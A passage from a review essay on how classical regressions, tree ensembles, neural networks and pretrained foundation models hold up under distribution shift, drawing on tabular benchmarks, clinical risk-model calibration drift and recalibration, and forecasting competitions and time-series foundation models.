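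Tree ensembles matched or beat methods designed for robustness or fairness on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost had significantly better overall and worst-group accuracy than networks trained with robust optimisation. The robustness and fairness methods had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Tree ensembles also needed less tuning, which makes them a good default when accuracy across groups matters.

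But these results are about mild shifts. For several of the same datasets, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. They calculated its relative regret:

(error of the model trained on the first group) / (lowest error a model of the same kind can reach on the second group) − 1

The regret was small, so the relation between inputs and outcome was similar enough across demographic groups for a model to transfer between them. Good performance across these groups is therefore weak evidence that tree ensembles will work well in a new country or a changed economy.

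### Tabular foundation models under shift

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the nine models they tested have no special robustness to distribution shift, although learning from millions of other tables might be expected to help such models cope with new populations. They tested the models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks with default settings, and report AUC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060.

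Losses measured by AUC follow a different pattern from the accuracy losses in TableShift. In the home-equity loan data, the share of the positive class rose from 26% to 57%, and XGBoost's accuracy fell by 31 points. The foundation models lost only a moderate amount of AUC on these loans. They lost the most on the data about lead in children's blood, where the share of the positive class changed by only 5 points. This ordering suggests that label shift does not drive the losses, although Loza and colleagues take their results as support for the view that it does. Pure label shift also leaves the expected AUC unchanged.

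The gaps are also uncertain because the in-distribution tests are small. The home-equity test has 278 loans, about 71 of them in the positive class. At an AUC of 0.72, the standard error is nearly 0.04, more than half of the largest gap in the study. Running the models with five random seeds does not reduce this uncertainty if the test cases stay the same.

The study's comparison of pretraining data is unreliable because Loza and colleagues group Google's TabFM with models pretrained on real tables, but also describe its training data as hundreds of millions of synthetic tables. Two of the nine models have no results on the voting task because they needed too much memory or computing time. More importantly for comparing model families, the study ran no regression or tree ensemble on the same tasks, so it shows that foundation models lose some discrimination under shift but not whether a logistic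 regression would lose more.

Changes over time and sudden moves to a new group may need different approaches. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a benchmark that splits its data by time because nearly all industrial tables change as they grow. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts TabPFN to data that change over time. Any model that learns a trend from dated rows could, in principle, follow a gradual change such as rising prices. It would have much less information about a sudden recession, because the earlier rows would not show the new pattern.

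### Corrupted training tables

The tests of label noise described earlier flipped or replaced labels at random. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, researchers at Morgan Stanley instead chose changes that they expected to specifically harm foundation models. They first found that TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote among similar training rows. If so, a wrong label does the most damage on a row that resembles many others, because that row influences many predictions.

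On 49 datasets, TabPFN was 85.4% accurate with clean training data and XGBoost was 82.8% accurate, a lead of 2.6 points for TabPFN. When the researchers added 50% more rows, filled with values drawn at random from each column, the lead was 2.4 points. When they flipped the labels of the rows most similar to the others, the lead grew to 4.6 points. TabPFN was more robust to the flipped labels in both senses, because it was more accurate than XGBoost and its accuracy fell less from the clean-data level (2.6 points, compared with 4.6 for XGBoost).

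A smaller test on 24 datasets also included a tuned multilayer perceptron and the foundation model TabICLv2. The table gives each model's clean accuracy in per cent and its change in percentage points after each corruption.

| Training table | TabPFN | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (accuracy) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| Noise rows added | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
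| Labels flipped on the most typical rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Labels flipped near the class boundary | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Inputs replaced by their cube roots | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −4.8 |

The multilayer perceptron lost the least when the labels of typical rows were wrong, but it still scored about 2 points below TabPFN. Taking cube roots of the values, which preserves their order, did not affect XGBoost. The multilayer perceptron lost almost 5 points, even though cube roots remove no information. "Neural network" is thus too broad a category for predicting how a model will respond to a corrupted table.

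The same study provides one of the few direct comparisons with a linear model. In five tests, TabPFN lost between 1.8 and 8.4 points of accuracy, while ridge regression lost between 0 and 4.3, and less than TabPFN each time. The researchers aimed all five tests at weaknesses of foundation models and designed one so that it could not affect ridge regression. The linear model was therefore more robust, in that it lost less accuracy, but the conditions favoured it, and its predictions were not necessarily more accurate than TabPFN's after the corruption.

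### Missing columns

A column may also disappear after training, for example when a hospital stops ordering a test or a credit bureau withdraws a score. Suppose a correctly specified linear model gives input j the weight wⱼ, and the analyst replaces each missing value with the column's average. The expected squared error then rises by

wⱼ² × variance of xⱼ

if the inputs are independent. With a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the increase is 0.25.

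If other inputs carry some of the same information, predicting the missing value from them works better. When a linear regression on the other inputs explains 80% of the variance of xⱼ, the increase shrinks to 0.05. Refitting the linear model without the column would do no better, apart from sampling error.

The same repair is less exact for networks and tree ensembles, because a prediction at the average input can differ from the average prediction. Suppose a tree predicts a default risk of 10% for credit scores above 600 and 30% for those below, and an applicant's missing score is equally likely to be 500 or 720. The tree predicts 10% at the average score of 610, but the average of its two possible predictions is 20%. An analyst can avoid this error by filling in several plausible values and averaging the model's predictions.

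## Evidence from clinical risk models

Doctors have long used regression models to estimate patients' risks, so medical researchers have tested neural networks against these established models, using patients from other places and later years.

### A network and a Cox model in new regions

In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) compared BEHRT, a transformer network that reads a patient's medical history in order, with QRISK3, a widely used Cox regression, for predicting cardiovascular disease within five years. They refitted the models on the records of 1.1 million English patients aged 35 or over. To test the models in new regions, they trained them on patients from the rest of England and tested them on the 23% of patients from three northern regions.

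The table gives each model's AUC, first from cross-validation on patients from all regions and then in the new regions. The random forest used the same predictors as QRISK3.

| Outcome | BEHRT | QRISK3 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 → 0.909 | 0.895 → 0.883 | 0.897 → 0.883 |
| Stroke | 0.957 → 0.932 | 0.874 → 0.865 | 0.877 → 0.866 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 → 0.929 | 0.838 → 0.830 | 0.850 → 0.840 |

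BEHRT ranked patients better than QRISK3 after the shift, but its ranking performance fell more, so which model was more robust depends on the definition used. For heart failure, BEHRT's lead shrank by more than half, from 0.059 to 0.026. For coronary heart disease, it hardly changed, from 0.113 to 0.099.

BEHRT could use 6,366 distinct codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, as well as their order and the patient's age at each event. QRISK3 used 21 predictors, and some were missing for most patients. Smoking status, for example, was missing for 71%, so the researchers had to fill in plausible values.

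The random forest helps separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of model flexibility. It is much more flexible than a Cox regression, but with QRISK3's predictors it scored about the same, and its performance dropped about as much under distribution shift. BEHRT's extra input information probably explains much of its lead, and perhaps its larger drop too. Training a network on the 21 predictors alone would test this more directly.

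Rich inputs can carry information about how a hospital works. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and similar characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, order priority and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

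The selection of patients may also have favoured BEHRT. Li and colleagues included patients who developed heart failure within five years of the prediction date, and patients who did not but whose records continued for at least five years after it. They excluded everyone else as censored, because their outcomes were unknown. This removed about two-thirds of the eligible patients.

The records ended in 2015, so under these rules a patient with a prediction date in 2012 could be in the data only if they developed heart failure. BEHRT might have learned to predict heart failure from signs of a late date, such as a code for a new drug. QRISK3's predictors contain much less information about the date. If BEHRT learned this shortcut, the exclusion would not have affected all the models equally, though Li and colleagues consider the comparison valid because the exclusion applied to every model.

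Their test over time is less exposed to this problem, because its prediction dates went no later than 2010. They trained the models on patients with prediction dates up to 2000 and tested them on patients with later dates. All the models ranked patients less well as the years passed. BEHRT and the random forests declined more than the Cox models, but BEHRT still ranked patients best. It was also the best calibrated, followed by QRISK3, which was less accurate for patients at high risk.

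### Calibration drift

Calibration drift is a growing gap between a frozen model's predicted risks and the observed frequencies. It can become severe while discrimination stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Over a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

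The predictions rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably made operations safer for patients with the same risk factors. The model had no input that could reflect this improvement.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) tested whether some types of model drift less than others. They fitted seven models, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network, to 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. They then tested the models, without updating them, on admissions from each of the next nine years. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, so no model lost much of its ability to rank patients by risk.

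Calibration got worse for all seven models, all of which overestimated the risk. The overestimation grew over time for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the network. These two models also remained well calibrated over a range of predicted risks that covered more patients than the regressions' range did.

A second study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), used the same hospitals to predict deaths within 30 days. It trained seven models on admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again remained stable. Calibration declined in every model except the neural network, where it stayed stable. The random forest and ridge logistic regression drifted less than the remaining regression models.

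### Why some models drifted more

In the first study, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If this were pure label shift, every patient's odds would have fallen by a factor of 0.79, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of 16.5%. Every model would then overestimate risk, and Davis and colleagues did find that overestimation followed the falling rate. But label shift alone can't easily explain why the models came to differ, because the correction is the same for any model that was well calibrated at first.

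The models' patterns of drift diverged when the associations between predictors and kidney injury changed. It isn't obvious why the random forest and the neural network were more robust to this change, since they had also been fitted to the old associations. The study shows that the divergence coincided with the change in associations, but not that the change caused it.

Misspecification is a plausible explanation for the drift in the mortality study, which accompanied changes in the mix of patients. Suppose a regression lacks an interaction and predicts a 10% risk for each of two groups whose true risks are 5% and 15%. If the groups are equally large, the regression is right on average. If the first group grows to 80% of patients, the true average falls to 7%, but the regression still predicts 10%. A flexible model that had learned each group's risk would predict an average of 7%.

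The ridge-penalised regression also drifted less, and a penalty doesn't add interactions, so flexibility can't be the whole explanation. The penalty may have helped by shrinking coefficients that the training data determined poorly. Drift therefore depended on the type of regression as well as on the choice between a regression and a network.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on both sets of admissions, concludes that regression models need checking and updating more often than random forests and neural networks do. That seems reasonable for these hospitals, but both studies come from one health system, and the results of the next study partly conflict with it.

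### Drift in heart surgery

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) gave all their models the predictors used in EuroSCORE II, an updated version of the surgical model described above, to predict deaths in hospital after 227,087 British operations. They trained the models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on those from January 2017 to March 2019.

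They then fitted a straight line to each model's monthly scores. The table gives each line's starting value and slope, with the slope converted to change per year. The combined score is the geometric mean of five measures of discrimination, calibration and usefulness.

| Model | AUC at start | Change per year | Combined score at start | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.843 | −0.008 | 0.755 | −0.009 |
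| Random forest | 0.839 | −0.005 | 0.753 | −0.008 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | −0.011 | 0.742 | −0.008 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | −0.017 | 0.741 | −0.010 |

The neural network and the logistic regression started with the same AUC, but the network's AUC fell about 1.5 times as much. The logistic regression was therefore more robust in both senses, at least in ranking patients. The two tree ensembles had higher AUCs than either model throughout, and their AUCs fell less.

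Logistic regression was also the only model in the table whose calibration did not decline significantly. Calibration was measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions. The network started with the smallest error, but by March 2019 its error on the fitted lines was about 1.07 percentage points, compared with about 1.03 for logistic regression.

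That difference is too small to matter to a surgeon. Much of the monthly error is probably due to chance, since an average month had about 2,600 operations and 70 deaths. Over the whole test period, the error was only 0.3 points for both models.

The study's confidence intervals also make the results look more certain than they are. Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients and calculated a confidence interval for the average score across them. Drawing more resamples would narrow this interval, even with no new patients. XGBoost's combined score over the whole period was 0.728, with an interval of 0.728 to 0.729, but scores on individual resamples typically differed from the average by 0.005.

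EuroSCORE II came last, with an expected calibration error of 36 percentage points. This is hard to believe, because predicted and actual mortality both averaged about 3%, and the error can't exceed the sum of those averages, about 6 points. The scores were probably on a different scale when the researchers tested them.

### Mixed results for logistic regression

Other studies also disagree about which models stay well calibrated. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons for chronic diseases and reports that logistic regression kept a calibration slope close to 1 over time in several datasets. One of its main examples is a Japanese study of unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days.

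In *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024) trained models on 339,513 discharges from 38 hospitals in 2015–2017 and tested them on 118,074 discharges in 2018. Logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, tended to have a better calibration slope than gradient boosting but a worse average prediction.

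Gradient boosting also ranked patients better. With 102 inputs, its AUC was 0.740, compared with 0.720 for logistic regression and 0.664 for a neural network. With 1,543 inputs, the AUCs were 0.764, 0.755 and 0.720. The network was therefore the least robust as measured by its score on later patients. Iwagami and colleagues suspect that it scored poorly because nearly all the inputs were yes-or-no variables. The study doesn't compare these scores with scores on held-out patients from the training years, so it can't show which model's performance fell most. The readmission rate also changed little, from 6.8% to 6.4%.

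*Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* compared models for distinguishing type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults. On external data, the neural network had the best calibration slope, at 0.995, compared with 0.979 for gradient boosting, 0.903 for logistic regression and 1.412 for a random forest. The random forest's predicted risks were therefore too moderate, while those of logistic regression were slightly too extreme.

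Alabi and colleagues also cite a study of deaths among dialysis patients in which the calibration slope was 1.567 for logistic regression and 1.149 for boosted trees. They describe the slope of 1.567 as severe overestimation, but a slope above 1 means that predicted risks are too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk patients. No type of model was consistently the best calibrated in these studies.

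### Recalibration and refitting

A hospital can often repair a model that has drifted. Recalibration adjusts only the predicted probabilities, while refitting re-estimates the model's parameters. A cautious analyst would start with the smallest change and go further only if it isn't enough.

1. **Check the model on recent patients.** The analyst compares predicted risks with known outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. For kidney injury at a rate of 6.2%, 100 cases means about 1,600 patients.
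2. **Adjust the intercept.** As with the LendingClub loans, the analyst shifts the logit of every prediction by a constant so that the average matches the observed rate. This corrects pure label shift. For the fall in kidney injury, the constant is −0.23.
3. **Adjust the slope as well.** The analyst fits the calibration regression described earlier and uses its output as the new predictions. This corrects risks that are too extreme or too moderate, but the ranking of patients stays the same as long as the slope is positive.
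4. **Refit the model.** The analyst keeps the same inputs and estimates all the coefficients or weights again. This can repair a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome, and it can improve the ranking. It also needs more data, because it estimates many numbers instead of one or two.
5. **Rebuild the model with new inputs.** This is necessary when the change depends on something that the old inputs don't record, such as a new treatment that only some patients receive.

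Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and a new treatment then halves the risk for the 500 who have diabetes. Adjusting the intercept lowers every prediction to 15%, which matches the new average but is too high for patients with diabetes and too low for the others. Refitting a model that includes diabetes as an input can give the correct risks of 10% and 20%.

Recalibration requires only a model's predictions and the outcomes, so it works the same way for a regression, a tree ensemble or a network. If a hospital recalibrates regularly, differences in average calibration drift are therefore a weak reason to prefer one type of model over another. Refitting differs more between model types, because a network has far more parameters to estimate than a regression and its predictions also depend on the random seed.

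The best updating schedule may also depend on the model. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) used statistical tests to decide when and how to update two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. The models differed in when they needed updating and how much, so the researchers recommend basing updates on the data instead of using one fixed schedule for every model.

Refitting is less effective when outcomes take years to appear. Li and colleagues refitted their models every year, but used training patients from about five years before the test patients so that the outcomes would be known. The AUC then varied by less than 2% over time, but calibration hardly improved, especially for heart failure, whose frequency had changed the most. They conclude that updating can't correct for a change in the frequency of the outcome, but this applies only to updating on old outcomes.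 An intercept estimated from equally old outcomes would have the same problem. A model that predicts deaths within 30 days can use much newer data.

A successful model can also appear to overestimate risk if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths. Recalibrating it on those outcomes could then make similar patients seem safe to leave untreated. The underlying difficulty, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

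### Inputs and local data

In *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (October 2026), Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues argue that a model's architecture matters less than how many predictors it uses and whether a hospital adapts it to local patients. They reviewed 13 studies of models that predict kidney injury 24 to 48 hours ahead. AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 in internal tests and from 0.58 to 0.87 in external ones. Only two studies formally assessed calibration. One found good calibration at every site, and the other found that the model overestimated risk.

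The argument is plausible, but it is an inference from three studies, and the review doesn't present any of them as a comparison of simple and complex models under the same shift. The best support comes from a random forest with 20 predictors. Its AUC was 0.85 internally and 0.74 to 0.81 at five other Chinese hospitals, and the model improved when researchers refitted it locally. This supports refitting more than recalibration, which wouldn't have improved how the model ranked patients. The review also doesn't identify any of the externally tested models as a regression, so it can't show how classical models compare with networks in a new hospital.

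Results also varied between sites. One network in the review had an AUC of 0.720 internally, 0.577 on one external dataset and 0.798 on another. The gap between the two external results is larger than most of the differences between model types in this section, and it resembles the spread of results for tissue images from an unseen hospital.

Better-chosen inputs can make predictions more robust to distribution shift even when the model stays the same. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) studied what happens when a hospital changes its electronic record system and the same measurement appears under a different code. Models trained only on the old records lost up to 0.29 AUC in predicting deaths, and a random forest did worst. Grouping the raw codes into clinical concepts, so that old and new codes for the same measurement counted as one input, cut the loss to 0.06.

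## Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting always risks distribution shift, because forecasters fit a model to past data and use it to predict the future. But the true outcome often arrives soon after each forecast, and the model can use it in the next one. A model that uses these outcomes well can recover from a shift before anyone refits it.

### Recovery after a jump

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level. After each new observation, the estimate becomes

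new level = α × observation + (1 − α) × old level

and the new level is the forecast for the next period. Suppose α is 0.5, and monthly sales jump from a steady 100 to 150 and stay there. The forecasts for the first four months after the jump are 100, 125, 137.5 and 143.75, so the errors are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. A forecast left at 100 is wrong by 50 every month.

Forecasts that recover faster after a jump are somewhat less accurate in calm periods. If the level is constant and each observation has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error of the forecast is 2σ²/(2 − α), which is 1.33σ² for α = 0.5 and 1.05σ² for α = 0.1. But with α = 0.1, the forecast for the fifth month after the jump would still be wrong by 33.

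Smoothing also responds the same way to a lasting jump and an outlier. If the 150 was a clerk's mistake, the next forecast is 125 even though sales are still 100. A method that adapts quickly to a shift is therefore less robust to a bad record.

Other models can also adjust their forecasts to new observations. A neural network can take recent values as inputs, but a linear regression on the calendar date alone does not use them unless someone refits it.

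### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes its history. The first version combined 45 variables chosen from 50 million search queries. It did well in tests on 2007–2008 data but missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Google Flu Trends' estimate was more than double the official figure. Google closed the service in 2015.

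Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that repeats the latest official figure, which is normally a week old. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The government later revises its figures, so this test gave the rule slightly better data than a forecaster would have had. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A linear regression on the latest figure had a slightly lower error of 0.24.

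The rule recovered within about a week of any change. Google Flu Trends had learned to associate flu with winter, and the relationship between searches and flu changed when news reports led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. This was a concept shift, and adding variables didn't help, which is consistent with Hand's argument. But Google Flu Trends was a linear model, so its failure is evidence about re-anchoring forecasts to recent data and provides little evidence about neural networks.

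### From M3 to M5

The researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised public forecasting competitions, known as the M competitions, since 1982. In the first, simple exponential smoothing did better than the more complex ARIMA models, according to the review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*. ARIMA predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, often after replacing the values with their changes from one period to the next.

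Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the third competition, M3. They fitted each method to one series at a time and held back the last 18 months to test the forecasts. The table gives the average percentage error over all 18 months for some of these methods. Theta is a simple method related to exponential smoothing, and ETS automatically chooses among several kinds of smoothing.

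| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 13–18 | All 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96 | 13.19 | 10.89 |
| ETS | 9.07 | 13.74 | 11.26 |
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 13.84 | 11.28 |
| Bayesian neural network | 9.39 | 14.80 | 12.09 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 9.53 | 15.00 | 12.29 |
| Last value, adjusted for season | 10.78 | 15.08 | 12.77 |

The two networks were the best of the machine-learning methods, but every statistical method except the last-value rule beat them. Removing the trend from the data may have raised the networks' errors slightly. In tests one month ahead, the perceptron's error was 8.39% with the trend removed, as in the table, and 7.96% without that step, compared with about 7.1% for ETS.

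*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) evaluated 61 methods on the 100,000 series in the next competition, M4. The organisers' summary, *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory and practice of forecasting* (University of Nicosia), reports that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a plain average of three smoothing methods. The winner, a hybrid invented by Smyl, was close to 10% more accurate than that average. It uses exponential smoothing to track the level and seasonality of each series, and an LSTM network trained on many series to predict what remains (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting*).

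Machine learning clearly won the M5 forecasting competition. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales in 42,840 series, which ranged from single products in single stores to the company's total. The winning team used boosted trees and was 22.4% more accurate than the best exponential smoothing benchmark. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes the success of boosted trees and neural networks as a reversal of earlier competitions.

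Only 7.5% of teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and more than half did worse than a forecast that repeats the last observed value. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% for total sales but only about 3% for individual products. Teams could also use data on prices, promotions and holidays, which standard exponential smoothing does not use.

### Learning across series

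The main change between these competitions was that the best entrants fitted one model to many series. The perceptron in the 2018 study could have up to five inputs and eleven hidden units, and so up to 78 weights. A typical series had 63 to 108 months of training data, so the network could have about as many weights as observations. Simple exponential smoothing estimates one or two numbers from the same data. A single network trained on 1,000 such series has about 80,000 observations, which is enough to estimate 78 weights.

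*t₀* (2026), which presents a pretrained forecasting model, describes the same development. ARIMA and smoothing fit a few parameters to each series, while boosted trees and later neural networks fit many more to whole collections of series. In the M5 competition, the top 50 methods all learned across series in some way.

Training on many series may also help with shifts. A collection of thousands of series contains many jumps, so a model can learn how series usually behave afterwards, even if the one it is forecasting has no earlier jump. This helps less when the new shock is unlike any in the collection. The M competitions measured accuracy on ordinary later data, so they do not show which methods lost the least accuracy in a crisis.

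### Linear models against transformers

Large networks don't always benefit from large collections. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues compared transformers designed for long forecasts with a single linear layer, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. According to *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024), the comparison showed that linear models are comparable to complex transformers and sometimes better. The linear models are classical in form but not always small, since predicting 96 future values from 336 past ones takes 32,256 weights.

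One version, NLinear, explicitly re-anchors by subtracting a baseline of recent values before fitting and adding it back to the forecast, as *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) explains. For example, an ordinary linear layer with weights that add up to 0.9 and an intercept of 10 is right when a series is steady at 100. If the series jumps to 150 and stays there, the layer keeps predicting 145. NLinear without an intercept predicts 150 once all its inputs come from after the jump.

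Zeng and colleagues present their models as simple baselines and warn that a one-layer linear model has trouble with changes caused by break points. The transformers were trained separately for each dataset, so the result doesn't apply directly to later pretrained models.

### Pretrained models and leaked data

Pretrained time-series models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. As with other pretrained models, overlap between their pretraining data and the test data makes them hard to compare fairly with ARIMA. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count from *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer and colleagues, 2025): of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining data.

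Leakage can also be indirect, for example when a model has trained on data from a neighbouring weather station that recorded the same storm. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without related series from the same period, and its error changed by about 12% on average.

The effect may be smaller in some released models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared American rain gauges whose records are in the training files of the model Chronos with nearby gauges whose records are not. Chronos forecast the leaked records no better than the others. Allowing for chance and differences in difficulty, leakage could have lowered its loss by at most about 5%. Each day of these records probably appeared only about once in pretraining, while planted copies had a detectable effect after 8 to 80 repetitions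 in most of the models the researchers tested. The 5% bound covers only one family of models and one kind of data.

To avoid leakage, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *It's TIME* from 50 fresh datasets. *TSFMAudit* (2026) found no evidence that these datasets had leaked into six pretrained models. However, TIME's main comparison is among 12 pretrained models.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included classical methods and collected every forecast before the outcome occurred. The table gives average ranks among 12 methods on ten live datasets over a month in mid-2026, where 1 is best. The first column ranks point forecasts by a measure that penalises large errors, and the second ranks the whole predicted distribution.

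| Method | Type | Point forecasts | Predicted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | pretrained | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | classical | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| ETS | classical | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | classical | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Toto-1.0 | pretrained | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Seven of the eight pretrained models had better average ranks than ARIMA on point forecasts, and a different seven did on distributional forecasts. Chronos-2 leads several static benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues attribute its poor rank on distributional forecasts here to weak robustness to drift. That explanation is doubtful, because Chronos-2 was among the models that ranked first in some weeks when later weekly rankings used the same measure. A month of data on ten datasets is probably too little to rank the pretrained models reliably.

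### A test on simulated series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated 7,200 test series from nine known processes, so that none could have leaked into training data. They compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with automatic versions of classical methods. Series had 24 to 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. Each combination of process and series length was a scenario, for a total of 36. The table gives each method's error divided by the lowest error in the same scenario.

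| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 and ARIMA were close in the median scenario, but TimesFM-3 did not do very badly in any scenario. ARIMA's worst result came from seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, where the automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model. Excluding the two-year seasonal scenarios, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. In those scenarios, ARIMA had the right form and there was enough data to estimate the model. Ebrahim and El-Kotory had also supplied the length of the season.

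Four other pretrained models lacked this good worst case, with worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, about as bad as ARIMA's or worse. When a growing series levelled off, TimesFM-3 and two other pretrained models also wrongly forecast a decline at horizons beyond two years.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not find TimesFM-3's advantage on real data. They tested it on 101 macroeconomic series, using observations from after the period its documented training data cover, and the difference from the classical methods was not statistically significant.

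### Breaks and the pandemic

One of the simulated processes had a sudden jump of ten noise standard deviations, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were slightly better than those of the classical methods, and its prediction intervals were much better. Its intervals were meant to contain 80% of outcomes and contained 83% to 89%, while the classical methods' intervals were about twice as wide and contained 97% to nearly 100%. The classical methods estimate their uncertainty from past errors, so one large error inflates the estimate. In a history of 100 observations, a single error of ten standard deviations roughly doubles the average squared error.

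Real breaks were harder for all the models. In one series from the live tests by Wen and colleagues, air pollution rose sharply. Four pretrained models underestimated the rise, and ARIMA's forecasts stayed near the old level. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly, ARIMA and the pretrained models shown with it all reacted too slowly.

*Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) compared forecasting models on two years of Covid-19 infections. For forecasts two or three weeks ahead, boosted trees did better than ARIMA with extra inputs during waves of infection but worse between them. The trees did better during waves even though their predictions level off outside the training range. The paper attributes this to ARIMA's assumption of stable dynamics, which a wave violates. The comparison included no neural network, so it doesn't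 show whether neural networks or classical models are more robust.

The start of the pandemic, otherwise a natural test for pretrained models, is now hard to use fairly. TimesFM-3's training data include Google search trends to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views to November 2023. Even if the test series were excluded, many related series would contain the changes of March 2020. A fair test needs either a model trained only on earlier data or a break that hasn't happened yet.

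### Noisy data from known equations

In some sciences, researchers know the equations that govern a system and need to estimate only a few constants. Wu, Yang and Kou (2025), in *Are Statistical Methods Obsolete in the Era of Deep Learning?*, compared two methods for this task. One is a physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which represents the system's path over time and minimises

average squared violation of the equations + λ × average squared distance from the data

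The other, MAGI, is a Bayesian statistical method. It starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and conditions it on both the data and the equations. It is more flexible than the classical models discussed so far but has far fewer parameters than the network.

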